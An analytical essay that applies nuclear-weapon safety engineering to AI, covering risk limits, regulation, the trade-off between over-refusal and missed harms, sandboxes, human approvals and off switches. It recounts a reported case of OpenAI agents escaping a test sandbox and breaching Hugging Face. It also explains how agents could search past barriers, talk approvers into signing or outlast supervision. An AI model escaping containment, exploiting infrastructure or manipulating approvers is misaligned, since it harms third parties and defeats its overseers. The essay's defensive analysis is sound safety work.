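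Khlaaf and Myers West are mainly concerned with military uses, where a buyer can specify what a system is for. They reject assessments of "general" safety and want limits for particular applications. That works for a targeting system, but a general-purpose chatbot would have no limit until somebody decided which of its uses the limit should cover.

The history of nuclear weapons supports only part of their argument about authority. A government official issued the limits, but he took the per-accident figure from Sandia's own engineers. The public had no say, though democratic deliberation might have produced a better limit.

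OpenAI has since conceded some of the principle. According to InfoCom, its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, and the company said that society should decide where those limits lie. The proposal did not settle how anyone would enforce them or what governments would do. OpenAI suggested basing the limits on perplexity, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and for a text of $m$ units (words or parts of words) it is

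$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\ln p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability the model gave to the unit that actually came next. A lower value means better prediction.

This would at least be a number, but it would measure capability rather than harm. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity values and that perplexity misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify the published values, which come from OpenAI's internal code. If society is to choose the limit, it will need a measure that outsiders can check.

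### Would a number be false precision?

Koessler and colleagues give several reasons to distrust estimates of AI risk. There have been few incidents to learn from, nobody understands well why the systems fail, and some dangers may be unforeseen. Companies know what their models can do but lack the intelligence that governments hold about potential attackers. A company under pressure to release a model could exploit this uncertainty to produce a low estimate, which would make its decision look more scientific than it was.

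Stevens distrusted such estimates for the same reasons, yet he and his colleagues at Sandia still worked to Walske's numerical limits. The objection applies much more to estimates than to limits, because engineers can show that a design fails a limit even when they couldn't prove that it meets one. A limit for an AI system could work the same way. If a developer promises that fewer than one in 1,000 attempts to get round its safeguards will succeed, and independent testers succeed once in every 20 attempts, the system has failed, and nobody needs to estimate the chance of a terrorist attack to show it.

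Testers can check modest limits directly. By the $3/n$ rule, about 300 failed attacks in a row support a success rate below 1%, and about 3,000 support one below 0.1%. The attacks must resemble those of a capable attacker for the result to mean much. Such a limit covers one safeguard and not the final harm, but it is much better than just calling the safeguard "robust".

For catastrophic harms, the advice of Koessler and colleagues seems right for now. A company or regulator should state the level of risk it is willing to accept, because others can then criticise that value judgement, but it should not release a model just because the estimated risk falls below that level.

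### What American and European rules enforce

The companies' frameworks have begun to gain some legal force. The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to evaluate their models, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. It identifies such models by a training threshold of $10^{25}$ computing operations. Stelling and colleagues explain that a developer can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, which requires it to give the EU's AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria, so the Office can examine the limits a signatory has chosen. But Levy and Perl find that neither the Act nor any other major set of rules specifies what probability of harm is acceptable.

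The United States had no binding federal AI law in early 2026, according to Levy and Perl. California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million each time they violate it. Stelling and colleagues say it is still unclear what would count as a violation.

California's approach may encourage companies to make vague promises, because each company's own words set the standard. A company can be caught breaking a promise to keep the success rate of attacks on its safeguards below 1%, but probably not a promise to have "appropriate" safeguards. A single limit for all companies would remove the advantage of being vague. OpenAI has called for international standards, and Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* quotes its hope for "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards".

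Outside checks also matter, because somebody has to find the violation. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the 12 frameworks they assessed no credit for involving an internal auditor. Sandia's assessors were in-house, but they had their own managers and funding.

### Refusing legitimate requests

An AI system that refuses a legitimate request fails as a dud weapon does. A developer can reduce dangerous answers by making the system refuse more often, and a system that refused everything would meet a "never" target. The developer therefore also needs an "always" target, such as a maximum share of legitimate requests that the system may refuse.

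The two targets conflict even with a very accurate filter. Suppose that 1 conversation in 100,000 seeks forbidden help, and that a filter blocks 99% of those conversations but wrongly blocks 0.1% of the rest. With 1.2 billion conversations a week, it would block 11,880 dangerous conversations and miss 120. It would also block about 1.2 million legitimate ones, roughly 100 for every dangerous one. A stricter filter that missed only 12 dangerous conversations but wrongly blocked 1% of the rest would block about 12 million legitimate ones.

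These rates are invented, but the imbalance arises whenever dangerous requests are rare. The average would also hide who is wrongly refused. Even at a rate as low as 0.1%, most wrongful refusals would probably fall on people such as virologists and security engineers, whose normal work resembles what the filter is designed to catch.

The 5 to 20% shifts that Levy and Perl cite concern harmful requests, so they do not measure the effect on legitimate users. They do suggest that small changes in wording can determine whether a model refuses. If borderline legitimate requests are equally sensitive to wording, a model may answer one researcher and refuse another who asks the same question in different words. Safety measures may also disadvantage legitimate users in other ways. Constantin puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of computing power, and OpenAI acknowledges that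 its stricter requirements slow its releases.

According to Koessler and colleagues, anyone who sets a limit has to make a value judgement about how to balance missed dangers against false alarms. Weapon designers avoided much of this dilemma because a weapon in a burning aircraft no longer had to work. An AI developer cannot make the same exception for a virologist's question, which still needs an answer.

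A developer can, however, give some users more access than others. Stelling and colleagues report that OpenAI's framework includes "trust-based access", which restricts some capabilities to vetted users, and that Meta's would limit access to its most dangerous models to a small number of experts. The developer can then make the public version refuse more readily without turning away every specialist.

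Restricted access also reduces exposure. If 100,000 vetted specialists each held ten conversations a week, a failure rate of one in a million would produce one failure a week instead of 1,200. Vetting should also leave fewer users with bad intentions, although criminals may steal accounts. Honest specialists who lack the right employer or paperwork will still be refused. Vetting does less to prevent accidents, because an agent working for a trusted security engineer can still attack the wrong system, and it may have the most dangerous capabilities the developer offers.

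## Can the approach work without a defined operating environment?

Weapon designers have a stockpile-to-target sequence that describes a weapon's route from storage to target, and trained crews guard the weapon along the way. Users of a general-purpose AI system, however, give it tasks its developer never listed and connect it to software its developer has never seen. If Sandia's engineers needed a description of the weapon's life to make it safe, an AI developer without such a description cannot copy their approach.

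Nuclear weapon engineers only partly needed a defined operating environment. They had to describe the normal environments, because the weapon has to keep working in all of them. But they could only give examples of accidents, and by the early 1970s they had learned not to design for those examples.

### Bunker Hill, 1964

On 8 December 1964, a B-58 carrying five nuclear weapons caught fire during an alert exercise at Bunker Hill Air Force Base in Indiana, according to the Defense Department account reproduced in the Broken Arrow Project's *December 8, 1964*. The bomber was taxiing and trying to turn onto an icy runway when the aircraft ahead of it increased power. The jet blast, the ice and the B-58's own thrust made it slide off the taxiway. Its left landing gear passed over one light fixture, grazed the concrete base of another and struck a concrete manhole box, and the aircraft caught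 fire. Two of the crew climbed out with minor injuries. The navigator ejected in his escape capsule, which landed 548 feet away, but he did not survive. Parts of the five weapons burned.

Cold weather and burning fuel are ordinary hazards at an airfield, and a designer could have tested a weapon against each, but the weapons' designers had not anticipated both at once. Donnell concludes more broadly from the accidents of the 1960s that one accident may involve fire, crushing, shock and stray electricity, so designers should assume that these happen together, or one after another in the worst possible order.

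Nobody could list every possible accident, because hazards can combine in too many ways. If an accident can involve one or more of six hazards (cold, fire, crushing, shock, water and stray electricity) in any order, there are 1,956 possible sequences. If each hazard can also be mild, moderate or severe, there are more than 730,000, and that count still leaves out details such as which side of the weapon the fire is on and how long it burns.

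Sandia responded by no longer designing for particular accident sequences. Donnell writes that the weapon must be safe "regardless of the accident scenario", including scenarios its designers never considered, and that the designers must be able to show this without defining the accidents precisely. *A thematic approach to system safety*, a Sandia paper in a journal on industrial process safety, recommends the method to other industries. It claims that engineers who use the method do not need to know how severe an accident could become, or to analyse many directions, sequences and "time races".

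That goes a little too far, because the weak link in each weapon still has to fail before the strong links do. Wolfgang calls this a "thermal race", and he claims only that ENDS "may" protect against accidents nobody has thought of. Still, the engineers now had to answer only a few questions about a few parts instead of hundreds of thousands of questions about accidents.

### What makes an unlisted accident manageable

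This exchange was possible because a detonation requires energy of the right kind to reach a few components inside the exclusion region, and most other things that can happen to the weapon don't matter. For any accident, familiar or not, the designer can ask whether such energy could get in while the weapon still worked.

Materials also fail in known ways, and often stay failed as conditions get more severe. A weak link that fails permanently at a given temperature will also fail in any hotter fire, so nobody has to predict how hot the fire will be. According to Brewer, engineers can call a safe response predictable only if they can identify the property it depends on, analyse it, test it physically, reproduce it in manufacture and verify it in the finished product. A melting point meets these conditions fairly well, unlike the behaviour of a charred circuit board.

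A third fact is that neither the weapon nor the accident is trying to achieve anything, which is obvious enough that weapon designers rarely need to mention it. Fire does not search a barrier for its weakest point, though an accident can still expose one by chance. Malcolm Jones of the Atomic Weapons Establishment, Britain's warhead laboratory, illustrates this in *Chasing the Black Swan* (2023) with the plot of an old film. A bird disables one engine of an airliner, and the jolt spills the captain's coffee into an unsealed equipment box. The coffee interferes with the circuits underneath, and the other engine stops. The captain heads for a beach and hits a pier that a contractor should have demolished the week before.

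Jones uses the story to show how hard it is to know everything that can affect a system. But each event in it was an accident, and long chains of accidents are rare because nobody arranges the events, as an attacker would. Sandia National Laboratories treats attackers separately from accidents because attackers' abilities change, and it calls its design principles for them "threat-independent." The military and the government's nuclear security agency add physical protection.

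### Do AI systems meet the same conditions?

None of these papers applies the conditions to general-purpose AI. The condition about energy and components has a reasonable counterpart for some AI harms. For example, an AI agent can delete a company's database only if a command reaches the database with valid credentials. Engineers can look for every path to that outcome without knowing what task the agent was doing or why it went wrong.

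For harmful advice there is no such narrow path. Text that teaches a medical student how a disease spreads reaches the screen in the same way as text that helps someone spread it on purpose. A barrier that blocked all text would stop the harmful advice but would also make the system useless.

Predictable failure is a much bigger problem. Sandia National Laboratories' *The Digital Assurance for High Consequence Systems (DAHCS) Mission Campaign Whitepaper* (2024) explains that engineers cannot evaluate even ordinary digital equipment as they evaluate analog parts, because a chip with billions of transistors has more possible states than there are particles in the observable universe. Even 266 bits of memory, or about 33 bytes, would be enough, since $n$ bits have $2^n$ possible states and physicists usually put the number of particles at around $10^{80}$.

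The white paper's main concern is discontinuity, because a tiny physical or electrical disturbance can completely change what a digital system does. A large number of states would not matter much if similar states led to similar behaviour. Engineers can predict the strength of a block of steel, for example, without examining its enormous number of states. An engineer who sees a capacitor fail at 300°F and at 320°F can be confident about 310°F, but a tester who sees a program handle the inputs 300 and 320 correctly cannot be nearly as confident about 310, because the program may contain a special rule for it.

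Language models have a version of this problem, since small changes in the form of a harmful request can switch them between refusing and complying. They do well on one of Brewer's five conditions because a developer can copy a model exactly, whereas no factory can make two identical capacitors. But developers have not yet identified a property inside a language model that guarantees a refusal the way a melting point guarantees that a capacitor fails.

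Many AI agents also pursue goals, at least in the sense that they keep trying different ways to finish a task. If a barrier blocks the task, getting round it may become part of the task, even if the agent has no malice. Suppose one action in a million would get through the barrier. An occasional random error would almost never do so, but an agent that made a million independent random attempts would succeed about 63% of the time, and one that learned from its failures would probably need far fewer attempts. A chatbot's barriers can face the same kind of search even if the chatbot pursues no goals, because a hostile user can keep trying different prompts.

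Sandia did not need a full list of accidents because its engineers could predict how a few parts would behave in all of them. AI developers cannot yet make such predictions for a model, which is a bigger obstacle than lacking a full list of its uses.

### The case that nobody can write the specification

In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?*, Steven Byrnes describes the difficulty more broadly. Byrnes researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI with at least the general abilities of a very capable person. He previously worked as a physicist at an engineering firm where colleagues built things like guidance systems for submarine-launched nuclear missiles, though he did not do that work himself and doesn't claim to be an expert in it.

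He was answering Joshua Achiam, now OpenAI's head of mission alignment. In 2021 Achiam called it a very stupid mistake for people worried about AI catastrophe to reject the safety practices of other engineering fields. A year later he called for a written specification, hundreds of pages long, setting out specific behaviours and acceptable errors for each area where people use AI.

As Byrnes describes it, high-reliability engineering begins with knowing exactly what a device should do in every situation that matters. Engineers also need to know its environment, including temperatures, vibrations, loads and adversaries, and to understand the device well enough to calculate from its components' tolerances that it will work. Their tests produce many measurements to compare with those calculations, not just a pass or fail, and a mismatch may reveal something they left out. Byrnes's colleagues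 used these methods on a component for the Parker Solar Probe. They could not test it in the Sun's corona beforehand, but it worked there the first time.

Suppose somebody asks an AGI to build a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, as Jeff Bezos did. When Bezos founded Amazon in 1994, nobody could have specified how he should run a cloud-computing business, because no such business existed. Byrnes argues that an AGI would be valuable because it would likewise find things to do that its owners had not imagined. It would also make too many decisions, too quickly, for people to check. Nobody can write a specification for this AGI comparable to a bridge designer's limit on how far a bridge may sway in a given wind.

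Byrnes still thinks AI developers need such rigour. AGIs will have to behave well the first time they have an opportunity to take power irreversibly, without a rehearsal, just as the solar probe had to work without one. He regards the engineers' methods as the bare minimum for getting something right the first time in a new situation. He guesses that a useful specification would describe the AI's motives or disposition instead of its actions, but he doesn't know how anyone would write or test one. He also doubts that AI companies have the time, the culture or, in most cases, even the desire to do the work.

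His argument is convincing about the "always" half of the requirement, because nobody can specify correct behaviour for a system whose purpose is to invent new kinds of behaviour. It is less decisive about "never". Byrnes does not discuss ENDS, but Sandia managed without one of the three things he says engineers need, a complete account of the environment. Another was a specification, and for accidents Sandia's consisted of one forbidden event and a limit on that event's probability. Nearly all the effort went into the third, understanding how the parts that mattered would behave.

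### Could developers specify only what is forbidden?

Byrnes considers a similar idea, that developers need only list what an AGI must not do, such as breaking the law, but says nobody knows how to engineer even that to the standard we expect of a bridge. He argues that a clever enough AGI that obeys the letter of the list will find loopholes, however long the list is. If it obeys the spirit, the list could be one item long ("Don't do bad things"), and he sees no reason why 300 pages would be easier to enforce.

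He is right that writing a rule does not make a machine follow it. Walske's limits fit into a few sentences, but Sandia needed years of work and new kinds of hardware to design weapons that its engineers believed would meet them. But he seems to dismiss the longer list too quickly. "Don't do bad things" gives testers nothing to check, since they may disagree about whether helping someone pick a lock is bad. A detailed document settles some of those disagreements in advance. One commenter on the essay notes that AI laboratories already write long specifications for their chatbots, covering topics such as requests for biological weapons and medical advice, and expand them as the models become more capable.

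Another commenter suggests starting from unwanted outcomes, an approach associated with Nancy Leveson, who studies how to prevent industrial accidents. Engineers identify each outcome they want to avoid, then find the states in which events outside their control could cause it. If lightning must never strike a device, they have to keep it from being outdoors in a thunderstorm. They don't need to specify everything else the device does. This is much closer to ENDS than a list of laws is, but it works only if engineers can recognise the dangerous states.

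Another objection is that AI improves gradually, so developers can learn by trial and error. Byrnes replies that if people feared a nuclear bomb of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere, they would not make it safe by testing a bomb a tenth of the size, then one two tenths of the size, and so on. They would learn little about the next bomb from each successful test unless somebody understood what would make the air ignite. Weaver uses a similar argument against the claim that old weapons were safe because none had gone off. He quotes the physicist Richard Feynman, who compared the space shuttle's record before the Challenger disaster to surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

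With a good theory, small tests would be very useful, because engineers could use them to check and adjust the theory before the large test. The disagreement about gradual progress is therefore about how well engineers understand the system. Trial and error also works well when errors do little harm, as when a chatbot formats a table badly.

### Reliable on a dry track

A commenter raised a more practical objection, that Byrnes was asking too much of robust engineering. The commenter argued that car engineers make cars much safer without solving every problem that cars cause for society. AI developers could likewise aim for very high success rates on narrow tasks, such as having a language model resist certain kinds of hack in 99.99% of its responses.

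Byrnes replied that this was like a plan for making cars safe on a dry, warm, indoor track at under 10 kilometres an hour. Such a car might be 99.99% reliable on the track but 10% reliable, or completely unreliable, at high speed in cold rain. He distinguishes reliability, doing a specific thing well in a specific situation, from robustness, continuing to do it when the situation changes. He thinks language models are more reliable than robust, and notes that years of work have not produced one that nobody can "jailbreak", or trick into breaking its rules.

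The difference can be very large. If a share $s$ of a system's uses are unlike anything in its tests, its overall failure rate is

$$(1-s)\,p_{\text{familiar}} + s\,p_{\text{unfamiliar}}.$$

With Byrnes's figures, a system fails once in 10,000 uses in familiar conditions and 90% of the time in unfamiliar ones. If only 1% of uses are in unfamiliar conditions, it fails about once in 110 uses overall, about 90 times the rate found by testing in familiar conditions. More such tests would measure that rate more precisely but would not address the failures in unfamiliar conditions. The overall failure rate would stay below 2 in 10,000 only if fewer than about 1 in 9,000 uses were in unfamiliar conditions.

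The commenter is right that reliable components are worth having, and most people use AI for fairly ordinary things. But a developer who quotes a success rate also needs to say which conditions it covers and how often people use the system outside them. A capacitor melts at the same temperature in a laboratory as in a burning aircraft, but an AI model can sometimes recognise a test and behave differently in it. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of how the model will behave in ordinary use.

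A nuclear weapon is not robust by Byrnes's definitions either, since it is supposed to stop working in a fire. ENDS makes only the weapon's safety robust, which is much easier than making the whole weapon robust.

### Stating where the track ends

Engineers of automated vehicles deal with the dry-track problem by stating an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work safely. For example, a driverless taxi's domain might be the mapped streets of one city, at up to 40 miles an hour, outside snow and heavy rain. The company's safety claim covers only those conditions, so the company can test the car in a representative sample of them.

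The taxi also has to detect when it is about to leave its domain, and it needs a safe response. It can measure the rain and its own position, and it can pull over if the weather turns bad, but pulling over is not always safe, for example on a level crossing. Sandia's division between normal and abnormal environments has a similar purpose, but a bomb in a fire does not have to detect anything or make a decision.

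Restricting an AI system to a particular deployment can similarly restore a defined environment. Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose language model only to sort referral letters from family doctors into 12 departments. The hospital can collect several thousand past letters, have clinicians label them and measure how often the model chooses the wrong department. It can repeat the test every few months in case the letters have changed.

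The edge of this domain will be harder for the hospital to detect than the taxi's. No instrument measures whether a letter is ordinary, and one that contains hidden instructions to the model may look just like the others. The hospital can protect itself better by restricting the model's output. If its software accepts only 12 possible answers from the model and gives the model no other connection, the worst possible result is that a letter goes to the wrong department. That could delay an urgent operation, so the error rate still matters. But the hospital has ruled out an attack on its patient records by this route without listing every letter that might cause one, which is quite close to what Sandia's engineers did.

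Jones describes a similar aim in warhead safety. His laboratory tries to draw the system's boundary as tightly as possible and keep the safety argument simple, because every additional influence makes the system harder to understand. He considers this better protection against unknown dangers than a numerical risk assessment, though he wants both. He also wants a permanent group of experts who are free to keep looking for flaws after the formal reviews end.

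A deployment with a tight boundary loses much of the generality that made the model attractive. The hospital cannot use the same deployment to answer the doctors' letters or book appointments. Each new use needs its own tests, and each new connection gives the model another way to do damage. If staff start pasting in emails from patients, the old error rate no longer applies. The model itself remains as general as before, so the hospital's restrictions don't make it safer for anyone who uses it elsewhere.

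Some restricted systems would still be very valuable. One commenter on Byrnes's essay gives the examples of an AI that writes mathematical proofs, which other people or programs can check, and an AI that writes software inside an isolated computer. The commenter would keep the most capable systems in such narrow settings and use high-reliability engineering to make sure they stay there. Byrnes thinks there is strong economic pressure to build AIs that can run whole companies for years without supervision instead. His argument seems hard to answer. Restricting a deployment can make it much safer, but a less careful competitor may then sell something more useful.

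### How Sandia treats software and machine learning

Sandia's researchers face this problem because modern weapons and satellites contain digital parts. Their 2024 white paper describes a seven-year, $45 million research programme on assuring such parts in what they call high-consequence systems. These include nuclear weapons, hypersonic vehicles, satellites and individual pieces of critical infrastructure such as nuclear power generators. The white paper describes present methods as slow, costly, dependent on individual experts and rarely able to scale to more complex technology.

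It calls general-purpose digital assurance a "wicked problem" and says methods must be specific to the system and the situation. High-consequence systems at least have very specific missions. The researchers started with small controllers, each running a simple program on one processor core, and set themselves three exercises. The first is to reassess a controller within two weeks of a technical surprise, such as a failed test. The second is to build a modified controller within six months, with as much assurance as that time allows. The third is to try to build an entirely secure controller at whatever cost, which they assume is impossible.

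That assumption should worry anyone who hopes to assure a language model, which is a vastly more complicated program. But the standard is extremely strict. In the hardest version, the attacker has a state's resources and help from an insider, either a person or corrupted software. The programme also concentrates on controllers that fail to function, so it is mostly about "always". Preventing only one particular accident would be easier.

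Machine learning adds a difficulty because nobody writes the rules the program follows. In *Test and Evaluation of Systems with Embedded Machine Learning Components*, Smith, Martinez and colleagues describe how an independent team at Sandia would assess such a program. The team would use statistical tests to compare the training data with samples from the deployment environment and, if possible, retrain the model in similar conditions. It would also ask whether the developers understand and have documented how the model fails. Smith and colleagues write that mismatch between training data and the real environment has proved to be a key limitation of machine learning, and that changes in an environment are difficult to predict. Their method therefore depends on having a deployment environment to sample.

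Sandia cannot always get good samples. In *Evaluating a Credibility Technical Basis Towards Trusted AI for High Consequence Applications*, Acquesta (2024) says that national security work often has sparse data and requires predictions outside the range of the data. She proposes adapting a scale that the weapons laboratories use to judge computer simulations. At the scale's lowest level, engineers deal with uncertainty by judgement alone. At the highest, they treat every source of uncertainty comprehensively, make no significant assumptions and submit the result to independent review.

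One usual check on a simulation is whether the program solves its equations correctly. A machine-learning model does not start with equations, so the check has no direct equivalent. Acquesta therefore begins with hybrids, in which scientists write the equations they trust and a neural network learns a correction for what those equations miss. One of her examples is a model of how an epidemic spreads. The correction can make the predictions more accurate, but the network adds its own uncertainties, and she asks why anyone should trust it.

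A trial safety review in 2025 used an even more restricted system. *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025) describes the review, a joint exercise by Argonne National Laboratory, Sandia and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates American nuclear power. Argonne submitted a program that monitors equipment for purifying liquid sodium at a test facility for advanced reactors. The program compares sensor readings with a physical model of the equipment and ranks the faults that could explain any difference.

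The reviewers still asked how accuracy varied with each input, what happened if the operators removed a faulty sensor, and how anyone would decide that the program needed recalibrating. Vilim and colleagues concluded that the accuracy required of an AI component should depend on how its errors affect the safety of the whole system, and that the best-performing model might not give the safest system. Engineers can work out what a missed fault would do to a sodium purifier, but the developer of a general-purpose model cannot work out the effects of its errors until somebody decides what to connect it to.

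## What could serve as an exclusion region, strong link or weak link around an AI system?

The reviewers of Argonne's sodium program could judge its errors because they knew what equipment it monitored. But people may connect an AI model to almost anything, so engineers could try putting the safety features in the connections. Robin Bloomfield of City St George's, University of London, and John Rushby of SRI International, who study how engineers justify confidence in critical computer systems, recommend something similar in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024). They would let an AI system do its work and rely on simple, conventionally engineered components around it for safety.

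They write mainly about aircraft, cars and chatbots. Neither they nor Sandia's engineers match AI safeguards to exclusion regions, strong links and weak links, so the comparisons below are inferences from what each group says about its own field.

### Simple components around the AI

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing alone cannot support a claim that a system fails less than once in a billion uses. Such a claim also requires a nearly complete understanding of the system's critical parts, which nobody has for a neural network. They conclude that safety should depend on the AI as little as possible. This resembles the older practice of putting commercial software of uncertain origin into critical equipment and building checks around it.

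Their clearest example is an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays within a defined block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can track the aircraft's position, and an ordinary guidance system can take over if the aircraft leaves the block. Neither uses AI, so engineers can assure both by established methods, however erratically the AI flies inside the block. Sandia likewise designed weapons to stay safe however most of their parts failed.

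A self-driving car is harder to guard because the guard has to recognise pedestrians and other cars, which usually takes AI. A simple automatic brake helps, but it doesn't prevent every kind of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study that sorted 5.9 million accidents into 37 categories, and tests in which automatic brakes did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. The car also has to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger the brake. One solution is to give the vehicle a simpler job, such as running as a shuttle bus on its own isolated track, where the guard does not need to recognise other traffic.

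Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that developers can avoid all this by fixing the model's faults as they appear. They explain why with an example from the safety engineer Philip Koopman. Suppose one system has 100 serious faults, each causing a failure once in 100 million uses. Another has 100,000 faults, each causing a failure once in 100 billion uses. Both systems fail about once in a million uses. After a billion uses, the first developer will have seen practically every fault and can fix them all. The second will have seen about 1,000, or 1%, and fixing those lowers the failure rate by only 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the serious failures of language models to follow the second pattern.

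They also distrust "guardrails" built into the model itself. If the model misunderstands a situation, a guardrail that relies on the same understanding will probably miss the danger too. They accept that such guardrails may help, but think nobody can say with confidence how much.

### Four tests for a safeguard

How the weapon's links work suggests four tests for a safeguard around an AI system:

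1. It is passive, so it works without power or a decision.
2. It is in a path that the harmful act has to take.
3. Its failure is irreversible, like that of a melted capacitor.
4. There is a physical or logical reason to expect it to act before the barrier fails.

The last two tests apply mainly to weak links. A barrier or strong link does not have to break early, but designers still need to know what happens when it breaks.

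### Network boundaries as exclusion regions

The usual boundary around an AI system is a "sandbox", an isolated computing environment that limits what the system can reach. Sandia's exclusion region encloses a weapon's dangerous components to isolate them from an accident outside, whereas a sandbox encloses the AI system, the source of the trouble, and leaves everything dangerous outside. A sandbox therefore has to block every route from the system to every possible target.

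In July 2026, agents running OpenAI's models escaped the sandbox in which the company was testing how well those models could hack. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. In its August summary, OpenAI says that the models, "operating under reduced safeguards", communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited flaws in shared infrastructure, gained internet access and entered other organisations' systems. According to SC Media's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*, the agents were supposed to have only a restricted connection for installing software, but the service that handled it had a previously unknown flaw.

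A restricted connection fails the first test because it depends on software making the right decision about each request, and it was in the path only as long as that software worked. The service was a conventional program, which counts against taking "conventional" to mean "safe". Bloomfield and Rushby also ask for guards that are simple and thoroughly assured, and a service that fetches and stores software packages for many users is not simple.

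Rafe Pilling of the security company Sophos told IT Brew, in *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox—and caused chaos*, that the right environment for such a test is completely "air-gapped", with no internet connection. An air gap comes much closer to Sandia's barrier. It needs no power, makes no decisions, and has no service on the boundary to attack. OpenAI would have had to load all the software beforehand, which seems a small burden for a hacking test. An agent that books flights needs the internet, so this kind of exclusion region suits laboratories much better than most products.

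Horatau (2026), a security engineer, regards the breach in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* as an ordinary failure to keep systems apart. He objects that every agent could reach a shared component with network access. He adds that security engineers have struggled with sandboxes for over 30 years, so designers of modern ones, such as those in web browsers, assume that an attacker will eventually get out, and they limit the damage in advance.

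He is right about the design, but the AI still mattered, because an ordinary program would not have looked for a way out. SC Media reports that OpenAI said the agents used a substantial amount of computing power trying to reach the open internet.

The months before the breach also illustrate a missing weak link. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents used the shared service in unexpected ways to communicate in May, then compromised it and caused an outage in early July. They later escaped through a separate flaw in the same service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

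The outage was like a capacitor that fails in a fire and recovers as it cools. The service stopped, but it was running again when the agents used it to escape. If the outage had cut the connection until engineers rebuilt and inspected the service, the agents could not have escaped through it before then. With that design, ordinary faults would also have stopped OpenAI's tests, which a company in a hurry may find hard to accept.

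### Approvals as strong links

A strong link needs a signal that an accident is unlikely to produce. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent is an approval that depends on a secret the agent does not hold.

Suppose a company's AI agent prepares payments. The bank's computer rejects any transfer above $10,000 unless it carries a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The finance director keeps the key on a small device she carries. The safeguard is passive in that these transfers are blocked if she does nothing. It is also in the path, because the bank checks the signature before it makes the transfer.

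Telling the agent to ask permission before large payments would be much weaker, because the agent's own software would determine whether the rule applies. Eric Brandwine, an engineer at Amazon, told SC Media that security boundaries have to be in the infrastructure, "outside the agent's reasoning, where they can't be overridden".

People can also remove internal safeguards. OpenAI ran its hacking test without the classifiers that normally stop its models from pursuing high-risk cyber activity. IT Brew quotes the company as saying it wanted to measure the models' full ability. The reason was sensible, but removing the classifiers left only the sandbox to contain the models.

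Unlike a weapon's unique signal, the payment key has to be secret, because an agent may look for it. The agent may also try to guess it. At 1,000 tries a second, an agent could try every possible 24-event pattern in under five hours if nothing locked after a wrong event. A modern signature key typically has at least $2^{128}$ possibilities, so trying them all at a billion guesses a second would take about $10^{22}$ years.

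However, the agent does not need the key if it can persuade the director to use it. She may approve a payment because the agent has described it as a routine invoice. Her device can help by displaying the amount and the recipient's account from the request she is about to sign, instead of the agent's description, but it cannot verify that the invoice is genuine.

Approvals also lose their value when there are too many. Bloomfield and Rushby describe military intelligence systems that use AI to identify about 100 potential targets a day, compared with about 50 a year for people. People still have to approve each target, but this volume makes meaningful oversight difficult. One person would have less than five minutes per target in an eight-hour day. A weapon's strong link may never have to open, but an approval that somebody gives every few minutes is much more likely to become a habit. Human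 approval therefore suits rare and serious actions best.

Locking is harder to copy, because a company cannot accept the equivalent of a dud weapon. If one wrong signature permanently closed a company's bank account, a typing error or a hostile outsider could stop its business. A bank would more likely freeze the account until a person visited a branch. The freeze would be reversible, but the agent could not lift it.

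### Weak links and the off switch

A weak link has to leave the AI system unable to do harm before the barriers around it fail. Four candidates come out differently on the tests:

| Candidate | Passive? | In the path? | Irreversible? | Before the barrier fails? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch | No, somebody must notice the danger and press it | Only for the machines it controls | No | Only if somebody is quick enough |
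| Credential that expires unless a supervisor renews it | Mostly, but it needs a reliable clock | Yes, at any system that demands it | Only if nobody can issue another | Only if supervision ends first |
| Power supply that cuts out unless a supervisor renews it | Mostly, but it needs a reliable timer | Only for the machines on that supply | No, someone can restore it | Only if supervision ends first |
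| Deleting the model's weights | No | Only if no copies exist | Only if no copies exist | Only if somebody acts in time |

An ordinary off switch is an active safeguard because somebody has to detect the problem, identify the system causing it, decide to stop it and reach a switch that still works. The Hugging Face breach shows how the second step can fail. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous AI agent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face did not know whose agent it was, so it could not have asked the owner to switch it off. OpenAI announced five days later that the models were its own.

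Detection may also depend on AI. Hugging Face used AI to detect the attack, and Colin Shea-Blymyer of Georgetown University suggested to IT Brew that language models could read computer logs continuously, since no person can keep up with them. This may be the best method available, but an off switch that relies on it is only as dependable as the model reading the logs.

Railway engineers have long had a better arrangement, the dead man's handle, which stops the train unless the driver keeps holding it. An expiring credential works the same way. Suppose an agent's database password lasts ten minutes and a supervisor's computer renews it every five. If supervision ends, the password expires five to ten minutes later, even if nobody notices. An agent that takes 20 actions a minute could still take 100 to 200 more, so the designers have to decide how many unsupervised actions they can tolerate.

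This makes the "always" requirement harder to meet. If the supervisor's computer is available 99.9% of the time, everything that depends on it stops for almost nine hours a year. Stopping can also be dangerous. Bloomfield and Rushby give a halted train as an example of a safe failure, but an aircraft could crash if its controls stopped in flight because a password had expired.

The fourth test is the hardest for an expiring credential to pass. In a weapon, one fire heats both links, but an agent that attacks a network boundary does not necessarily disturb its supervisor. The credential expires if supervision is lost, but if the logs look normal, the supervisor's computer keeps renewing it while the agent works to get past the boundary.

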